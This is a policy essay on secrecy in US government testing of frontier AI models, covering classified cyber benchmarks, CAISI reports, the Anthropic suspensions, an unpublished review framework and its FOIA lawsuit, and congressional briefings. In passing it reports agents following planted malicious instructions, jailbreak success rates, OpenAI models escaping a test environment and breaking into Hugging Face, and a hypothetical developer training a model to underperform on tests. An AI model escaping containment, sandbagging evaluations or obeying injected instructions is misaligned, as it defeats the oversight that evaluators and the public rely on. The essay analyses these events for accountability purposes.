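The clause also directs officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". To share a classified assessment with researchers who lack clearances, officials would have to write an unclassified version, which the order does not require.

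The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director and other officials. The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, or to a finding that a particular model has crossed it. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) read the order as also letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments. If he is right, the head of an intelligence agency controls what outside researchers learn about the tests. On the narrower reading, the order does not assign the decision about sharing to anyone in particular.

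Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

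The order places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, though news accounts often describe them as a review before public release. It sets no length for the period between the two releases. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days. An earlier draft reportedly called for 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

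Government access to AI models comes with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. Companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models without these requirements, but they add secrecy unrelated to national security. Even if the NSA declassified all its test scores, it might still have to withhold whatever these terms protect.

Clause (c) bars any reading of section 3 as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Officials can still use other powers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company might therefore reasonably wonder how voluntary the framework is. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the order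 alone if officials kept a model for 40 days.

The Research Service also notes that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. A government system holding details about unreleased models would also be an attractive target for spies. How serious these problems are depends on the framework that officials wrote under the order, which is now the subject of a lawsuit.

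Section 2 of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Because the benchmark is classified, a hospital's network manager could be using a model whose government assessment she is not allowed to read.

### The replacement for the 2024 memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly covers AI that the military, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies use themselves. Its tests therefore assess whether a model is reliable and controllable enough for the government's own work, while the order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, whoever uses it.

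NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", so his instructions about who should test what no longer apply. Trump dropped the commerce secretary from the list of addressees, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention CAISI or repeat the instruction to test whether commercial models increase nuclear and radiological risks. Such testing may continue, since the Energy Department can do it under its existing authority. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, but outsiders cannot know whether it restores any of the missing assignments. The 2024 memorandum also had a classified annex.

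Trump also gave the NSA director and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The two officials had to prepare the methods "at appropriate classification levels", for review "prior to publication, where appropriate". This wording would allow a published method with a classified supplement, much as the classification rules recommend for documents in general. The memorandum also called for plans for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

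### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model tests while agencies carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI would keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Her statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

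The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern would justify cutting attack methods from a report, but hardly withholding the whole report, especially since Anthropic had already advertised what Mythos could do.

A better argument for a temporary pause is that officials were about to decide which cyber scores to classify, and they could not take back a score that CAISI had already published. A pause of a few weeks does little harm if someone is responsible for ending it.

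Before the instruction, CAISI had published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the first in September 2025 and the second, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. In the first, CAISI found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. When evaluators used a common technique for getting past safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A business could use these results to choose a model, and a reader could not learn from them how to attack anything.

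Budd cited both evaluations in his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. He argued that open findings help other researchers, build American expertise in testing, show how Chinese models compare with American ones, and help businesses avoid unsafe models. He did not object to the classified benchmark, and he praised the NSA's expertise. He asked that the two agencies work together and that, "to the extent possible", the White House allow CAISI's research to be published.

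This fairly narrow objection comes from a supporter of the administration's cyber policy. It is a strong argument for publishing assessments of Chinese models, but it bears less on whether the public should see what CAISI finds in an unreleased American model.

### What CAISI has published since

CAISI was publishing again within six weeks. The list of its news on the NIST website includes these assessments of particular models, to which the table adds the reported halt:

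| Date | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, tested with UK AISI before release | United States |
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *9 June 2026* | *The Journal reports the halt* | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | China |
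| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

The instruction therefore either was brief or had exceptions. The list cannot show whether officials now allow reports on Chinese models and suppress those on American ones, because the assessments from the year before the halt were also all of Chinese models. CAISI's confidentiality agreements with American companies could produce the same pattern without any new instruction, since testing a Chinese model that anyone can download doesn't require the company's permission.

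The risk of misuse explains the pattern poorly. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. CAISI's accompanying summary (2026) adds that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks on software. A criminal looking for a free hacking assistant would find this information more useful than a report on a closed American model whose developer can block him. CAISI was still probably right to publish, since the model was already public and defenders needed to know, but the same reasoning would support publishing a good deal about American models once they are on the market.

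The reports on Chinese models also provide information about American ones, which CAISI uses for comparison. It scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 percent chance.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a government can publish about hacking tests. One of the tests, ExploitBench, is public. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and it measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where a model runs code of its choice on the target. The most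 capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through it, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole route in one of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Readers can calculate this range because the two institutes published the number of attempts. The institutes also warned that the network had no active defenders and had an attack path deliberately built into it.

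For this comparison, the testers switched off some of the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The text mostly gives the results as averages for "the most cyber-capable" models. An average of 20 tasks out of 41 could mean that two models each completed 20, or that one completed 35 and the other 5. The difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding which model needs stricter controls.

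CAISI has also continued to publish guidance. In October it helped issue NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which anyone may share without restriction. It sets out ten voluntary practices for when AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's rules. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre was seeking comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. Outside experts can therefore help shape the government's public testing methods even where they cannot see the results.

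Both documents use "SI", for "super intelligence", because the unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop described it as "recently renamed" on 28 October. The change probably follows from an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISSI is the unit's third name. When the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security".

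Under its new name, the unit's mission still includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and working with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on test methods, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The division between open and classified testing therefore still exists on paper, although the memorandum that created it is no longer in force.

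### How Britain does it

UK AISI also tests models in private, often before release and under agreements with the developers. It too withholds many of its test questions and methods of bypassing safeguards, but it regularly publishes its conclusions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It also reported, without publishing the prompts that worked, that testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

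AISI also names American models in some of its findings, such as its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If American officials classified a similar result, they would be withholding from their own public something anyone could read on a British government website. AISI has also published an account of an incident of its own from August 2026, which a public body could easily have kept internal.

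Britain's example is good evidence that a government can test dangerous capabilities and still inform the public, but weaker evidence that the NSA could. AISI is a research body with no power to approve or block a model, so it has no pass mark for developers to aim at. It depends on companies for early access, which gives it a reason to leave out findings they would dislike, and outsiders cannot tell how often it does.

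## Undisclosed rules for releasing AI models

Unlike UK AISI, American officials can stop a company from releasing a model, at least in practice. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. By August they had written rules for reviewing other models before release, but they declined to publish the rules.

When officials hide the pass mark, the procedure or the legal basis for deciding whether an AI model can be released, outsiders can't tell whether officials are using their power properly. Hiding the test questions is different, because outsiders lose only a detail and the test works better. Suppose officials hold one company's model for a month and approve a rival's in three days. They may have found something dangerous in the first model, or they may simply prefer the second company. Anyone who has the rules can ask which of them the first model failed, but without the rules,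 outsiders have no way to judge which explanation is more likely.

Some secrets are a bit of both, such as a threshold whose exact wording would show which attacks officials fear most.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sent Anthropic a directive about its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) in a nonprofit's later lawsuit over the review rules. BIS had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

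A letter from five Democratic senators explains why the effect was so broad (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The directive told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials cited a national security concern without saying what it was. Later accounts described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

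BIS and Anthropic then negotiated in private. On 26 June BIS let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI also restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration but without a public order, and released it on 9 July.

The suspension may well have been justified. A jailbreak in a model that is good at hacking is a real danger, and officials who wait for a public hearing could act too late. But UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined, and outsiders can't tell whether this jailbreak was worse than those that testers find in other companies' models. They also don't know what Anthropic had to change before BIS relented.

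Courts can check the government when they can see what it did. In an August ruling, a federal judge called government actions separate from the June suspension, including the Pentagon's finding that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling makes it harder to ask the public to trust undisclosed decisions about the same company, though it doesn't show that the June suspension was improper.

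The senators wrote on 3 August, conceding that the administration might have been responding to a real threat. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their nine questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority, and how a company could contest a decision. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Finally, they asked about changes that officials had requested companies make to their models, "formally or informally", and whether anyone keeps records of those requests.

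The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. This is plausible, since a hospital or bank would hesitate to build on a model that might become unavailable within hours. One piece of their evidence is weak. A Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but AI shares rise for many reasons.

### Why the rules for secrecy should be public

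The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the classic argument for public rules in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Put into steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials use power on behalf of citizens and must answer to them for it.
2. Citizens cannot judge what they know nothing about, so accountability requires publicity.
3. Some policies that citizens would support work only if parts of them stay secret.
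4. Someone therefore has to decide which secrets to keep.
5. If officials make that decision in secret as well, they answer to nobody for it.

Thompson concluded that officials may keep a policy secret only if they justify the secrecy itself in public. In his terms, first-order secrecy requires second-order publicity. For example, police can disclose that they use unmarked cars, and voters can debate whether they should, without anyone publishing the number plates.

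Under the third premise, Thompson's argument allows some secrecy, because citizens also want policies that work. An AI test with secret questions easily meets his standard, because officials can announce that they keep the questions secret, explain that models might memorise published ones, and let people object.

One could reject the second premise, since citizens delegate much judgment to representatives. If a congressional committee had read and approved the rules, officials would answer to somebody. That would be an improvement, though citizens would still have to judge the committee without knowing what it had approved. However, Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the rules either.

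A more practical objection is that giving the reasons for a secret can reveal it. An official who says a threshold is secret because it concerns attacks on water pumps has already revealed part of the secret. Usually a more general reason is enough. In an emergency there may be no time to give any reason, and Thompson allowed for secrets that officials disclose and defend afterwards. On that view, BIS could legitimately have suspended the Anthropic models first and published its standards in July.

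### Deep and shallow secrets

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguished secrets by how much outsiders know about what they are not being told. A secret is shallow if people know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what. It is deep if a small group of officials hides even its existence, so nobody else can ask about it or challenge it. Pozen treated depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

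The classified threshold in the June order is a shallow secret, because the public order states that it will exist. The review rules are also a shallow secret, since reporters know roughly what they cover and Protect Democracy could sue for them. A FOIA request has to describe the records it seeks, so the group could not have requested a document that nobody suspected existed. Any informal demands that officials made of AI companies would be deeper secrets, since the senators had to ask whether there were any.

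The answers to Pozen's other questions are less favourable to the government. Executive officials and the large companies under review know the most about the rules, and both may prefer a quiet arrangement to a public argument. Officials have set no date for publishing the rules. A shallow secret is better than a deep one because people can complain about a hidden rule, but they still cannot check whether officials follow it.

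### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework the June order called for was complete by the deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

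Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials went over the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Even these companies may not be able to consult the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by September they were essentially relying on memory.

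What outsiders know of the terms comes mainly from anonymous sources, most of whom spoke to Axios:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk. Neither part of the definition is clear, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the government's review, a covered model sits in a high-security environment that logs all access, with limits on access by the company's own employees.
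- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, so no single office is responsible for it.
- Companies have no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that their models cause before release.

The framework's lack of a reporting procedure matters because in July OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published long accounts of the incident within about six weeks. People outside the process learned of the gap only because someone leaked the framework. If officials had published a draft, an outside reader might have pointed out the gap in August.

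Excluding open models is also a policy choice that deserves debate, since they reach similar cyber capabilities about half a year after closed ones. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the rules to open models. If it does, smaller developers, who often release open models, will be subject to rules that most of them have never seen.

### The reasons for withholding it

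According to the same outlet, the two main defences of the secrecy are that it protects national security and that the document is still evolving. The national security defence is stronger for some parts of the framework than for others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Thompson's argument supports a similar conclusion.

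The fact that the framework is evolving is a poor reason to hide it. Governments publish tax rules even though the rules change every year. If anything, frequent changes are a reason to publish dated versions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether officials treated two companies differently because the rules had changed in between.

A better defence is that the framework is voluntary, so it imposes no duty on anyone who doesn't sign up. But companies take part partly to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). After June they also had good reason to think officials could take their models off the market anyway. The framework also affects outside hospitals, banks and software firms, which have to wait while other organisations use the new models.

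Groups on both the left and the right criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which favours AI regulation, co-led a letter on 9 September from 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories asked the government to publish the rules' standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might need to withhold some portions. They also worried that rules known only to the largest companies would help those companies keep smaller rivals out. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* made the same complaint about competition.

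Secrecy may also undermine the framework's own goals. Companies that officials did not brief might not volunteer for a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

A columnist at Semafor argued that critics were giving the government too much credit. He wrote that nobody yet knows how to certify that an AI model is safe, and that the private sector knows far more about the subject than officials do. In his view, the government has no rigorous test to conceal ("there isn't a ball to hide yet"). He saw the framework mainly as a way to give officials early notice of what is coming, which could help with cyber offence and defence, and a government would want to keep that work private anyway.

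The first half of this is probably at least partly right. The framework is seven pages long, and its key terms are reportedly undefined. But the lack of a real standard would also be worth disclosing. If officials have no real standard for deciding which models are dangerous, they are using their own discretion, and a public that believes in a rigorous hidden test will trust the results too much. The head start explains why officials would hide what they learn from a model, but not why they would hide how long they may keep the model.

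### Who gets a model first

Trusted partners get a model early so they can strengthen their defences, as in Project Glasswing, but the government now helps choose the partners. Early access is also commercially valuable. A security firm that gets a new model a month before a competitor can find flaws in its own products and offer customers a service the competitor cannot match.

De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had access by early August under unpublished criteria. She called this "industrial policy without accountability". It is also unclear whether foreign governments qualify. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

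Keeping the partners' names secret has some merit, because a list of everyone who holds a copy of an unreleased model, or has access to one, would help a thief who wants to steal it. But Anthropic publicly named Apple, Google, Microsoft and other Glasswing partners, which suggests that the danger is not overwhelming in every case. The selection criteria are rules rather than facts about particular partners, so officials could publish them without naming a single company. They could say, for instance, that a partner must run critical infrastructure and meet a certain security standard. An excluded hospital network would then know whether to apply, and a legislator could ask why a firm with good political connections got in.

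### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, requested the rules under FOIA on 7 August. It asked BIS, the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws that the White House launched in July under the same order. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

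The nonprofit wanted the agencies to process its requests ahead of others. FOIA allows this when a group whose main work is informing the public shows an urgent need to do so. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the nonprofit to send its request another way. BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge theirs within ten days, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

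Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, which it admitted is uncommon in FOIA cases. It proposed that the agencies search for the records by 15 September and, by the end of the month, either produce them or justify withholding them. It argued that the records would lose much of their value before an ordinary case ended, because developers release new models every few weeks.

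It also pointed to a decision before Congress. GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official had said that without it the effort was "fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to decide whether to extend the law to support a programme whose terms it had not seen, which illustrates Thompson's second premise well.

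Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 15 September they told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority. The government responded on 30 October and withheld everything.

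### What the government withheld

The answer came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it without revealing the contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
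| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, so it is a surprising reason to withhold a framework that a White House official had described as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified the framework after the request arrived, which the rules sometimes allow, or only part of it may be classified. The letter warned of "grave damage" to national security, which matches neither the standard for Secret ("serious" damage) nor the standard for Top Secret ("exceptionally grave" damage). This may just be loose drafting, but a judge might reasonably ask which level the government meant.

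Most of the messages about trusted partners were emails, so either the companies received them on a classified network or officials later decided that the contents were classified.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires agencies to withhold. The government relied on the same 2015 law that supports GOLD EAGLE. That law protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It might cover something a company submitted about its own security, but it is harder to see how it covers a framework the government wrote itself.

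Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The government has a fairly strong case for using it, because it said the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to ONCD, and businesses normally keep such lists private. This also suggests that AI companies propose their own customers and officials approve them, so a firm that isn't already a customer may have little chance of being selected.

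The government invoked Exemption 5, which protects certain internal government communications, for deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. The exemption fits the May draft well, because the draft predates the order Trump signed and reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the finished framework less well, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that the exemption protects deliberation before a decision but not documents that set out an agency's working law. The protection for presidential communications can extend to final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal district judge in Washington refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive that officials had circulated widely, and warned against governing by "secret law".

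The May draft is also the only record that the government cited on legal authority. The government may be entitled to withhold its lawyers' advice, but the public is then not told what legal authority, if any, it relies on. FOIA gives people access to documents but does not require officials to explain themselves. The White House could still publish a paragraph naming the statutes it relies on, or say that a voluntary programme needs none.

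The government also claimed that it could not reasonably separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. This is hard to believe for the framework, which presumably repeats some of the public June order, such as the 30-day limit. The index also lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE participation terms, and it is unclear whether such terms exist in writing.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by 6 November. Courts tend to defer to agencies on classification, so the government could win on Exemption 1 even if its other grounds fail. A win would establish that the government may lawfully withhold the framework, but FOIA doesn't settle Thompson's question of whether it should.

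### Whether a published threshold would be gamed

The strongest argument for secrecy is that companies could game a published threshold and foreign governments could learn from it.

Gaming is a serious problem when a rule measures a stand-in for danger, because a developer can avoid review without making its model any safer. Several laws and proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. As De Mooy points out, a developer can stay under the threshold by training more efficiently, or can add capabilities afterwards with relatively little compute.

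A hacking test with secret questions is harder to game. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model counts as covered if it solves at least 60 of 100 tasks, and that the developer knows this threshold but not the tasks. A model that can solve 58 percent of tasks of that kind would still reach 60 by chance nearly four times in ten. To be about 95 percent sure of staying below the threshold, the developer would have to lower the model's true success rate to about 51 percent. That would mean making the model worse at hacking, which is roughly what the government wants.

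A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly when it recognises a test. Knowing the threshold score for release would make this easier to hide, because the developer could aim for a believable 55 rather than a suspicious 5. But a developer could also cheat without knowing the threshold, so officials need a way to detect cheating in either case.

In other fields, governments already publish rules while keeping some of the methods behind them secret. American export controls have long set public thresholds for companies, such as the length of an encryption key, while the assessment methods stay classified. Tax law is public, but the US tax agency keeps secret the formula it uses to choose which returns to audit. If crossing the AI threshold led only to closer review, the threshold would resemble the audit formula, and there would be a decent case for keeping it secret. But under the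 framework, the threshold also affects who may use a model and when, so it is more like the tax law itself.

How much a published threshold would help foreign governments depends on its level of detail. A threshold that named a particular type of power-station controller could reveal where American defences are weak. A general one, such as the ability to take over a company network without human help, would reveal very little, since UK AISI and CAISI already publish results on that sort of task. Officials could publish the general description and classify the exact number, so that developers would know roughly whether to expect a review.

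Concerns about gaming don't apply to most of the procedure. It is hard to see how a company could exploit knowing which official decides, what the legal basis is or how to appeal. Officials could black out the parts that might help a thief, such as the rules for storing an unreleased model. The companies with the most reason to game the framework have already gone over it with officials, while smaller rivals and the public have not.

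## Classified briefings and what legislators can do with them

Members of Congress can learn some of what officials keep from the public about AI, mainly through classified briefings. If they understand what they hear and can act on it, the public has some protection even without seeing the evidence. How much depends on practical details, such as what happens to a senator's notes and whether an aide can attend.

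### How a briefing works

Members of Congress don't need security clearances. Holding office gives them access to classified information, without a check of their debts or foreign contacts. House members swear not to disclose classified information except as the House's rules allow. In practice, the executive branch decides much of what members see, and the law lets the president limit notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders.

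In a typical briefing, officials from several agencies come to a secure room in the Capitol, give a presentation and take questions. Under the usual SCIF rules, any notes stay in the room or go into a safe. A closed committee hearing normally produces a transcript, but a briefing often doesn't.

A committee can also question the same officials in private and then in public. On 28 April 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) met witnesses in a secure facility, then held an open hearing with General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. After a private session, senators know which questions to ask in public, though Rudd could still decline to answer them.

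A member who wants to make something from a briefing public can ask the agency to declassify it. If the agency refuses, the Senate intelligence committee can vote to release the information, and if the president objects in writing within five days, the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate. The House has a similar rule. These procedures seem to work best when the president wants the information released. In 2018 the House committee's Republican majority used the House rule to release a memo criticising the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and Trump agreed. He objected to the release of the Democrats' rebuttal, which was published with redactions two weeks later.

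The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that this immunity covered what Gravel and his aide did at the hearing, but not their arrangements with a private publisher. The immunity doesn't stop the Senate from disciplining a member, or an agency from sharing less with that member afterward.

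### Why the number of aides matters

Congressional staff do need clearances, and each office can have only a few. A House member's personal office can employ up to 18 permanent staff, but in recent years it has usually been allowed only two cleared aides, generally without access to compartmented material. A senator's personal office has usually been allowed one aide with that access. Organisers may also restrict a large briefing to members.

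Secrecy limits what legislators can do after a briefing because aides do most of the follow-up. After an ordinary meeting about AI, a senator's technology adviser might read the relevant papers, call two professors and draft ten questions for the agency. After a classified briefing, the adviser may not be allowed to know what the senator heard. The one cleared aide is probably a defence or foreign affairs specialist who also covers Ukraine, Taiwan and the military budget.

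After a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". Rockefeller was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so most of his colleagues would have been less able to evaluate the programme.

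The intelligence committees have dozens of cleared staff, who can question an agency for months. Agencies sometimes dislike this. FAS's *Another Word on Diane Roark and Intelligence Oversight* defends a House committee aide whom an NSA official had criticised as intrusive, arguing that this was probably a virtue. That seems right, since an agency rarely volunteers the weaknesses in its own evidence. But AI bills also go through committees on commerce, banking and homeland security, which have fewer staff who can do this work.

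A large classified briefing leaves little time for each legislator's questions. About 70 senators attended the Senate's classified AI briefing on 11 July 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. They heard from officials including the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, and the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines. If the officials had taken questions for a full hour, each senator would have had about 50 seconds for a question and its answer.

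Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called the briefing a "candid, wake up call". Two months later, Axios' *Senate Intel gets in on the AI conversation* (2023) reported that lawmakers, including senators with access to sensitive intelligence, were "still all over the place on AI". This suggests that the shared secret information didn't settle much, but it is only weak evidence that the briefing failed, because well-informed people can disagree about watermarks and export controls.

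### Company demonstrations

Companies also show legislators AI models in private sessions, which people easily confuse with classified briefings. In a classified briefing, officials present government information and the law restricts what the audience can repeat. A company chooses what to show in its own demonstration, and legislators can generally describe it afterwards unless they have promised not to.

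In June 2026 Anthropic demonstrated Mythos behind closed doors to Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee. The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) repeats the account he gave Punchbowl News. By that account, the model followed Anthropic's instructions to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts, then found and fixed the same flaw. Garbarino said that 95 percent of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on. He also said, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is".

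His reaction is understandable, but a demonstration like this shows only that the model can do the task at least once. Garbarino's account leaves out how many times Anthropic had tried it beforehand, whether the company had planted the flaw, and how closely the system resembled a real bank's. An uncleared security specialist could have asked about all of this on the spot, if Garbarino had been able to bring one.

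It can be hard to tell the two kinds of session apart. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the same committee's staff on their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide called both sessions classified. Since officials can't normally classify a company's own test results, either the sessions included government information or the aide was using the word loosely. The difference matters to the staff who attended because it determines whether they can check what they heard with anyone outside.

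That same month, members of the committee watched a presentation on how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles told reporters afterwards that most of what he had seen was "readily off the shelf". Because he was free to say this, an outside expert could check his claim by testing models that anyone can download.

### What Senator Warner said about Mythos

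Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026. He said he had heard from the head of the NSA that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He was arguing for mandatory testing of new models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

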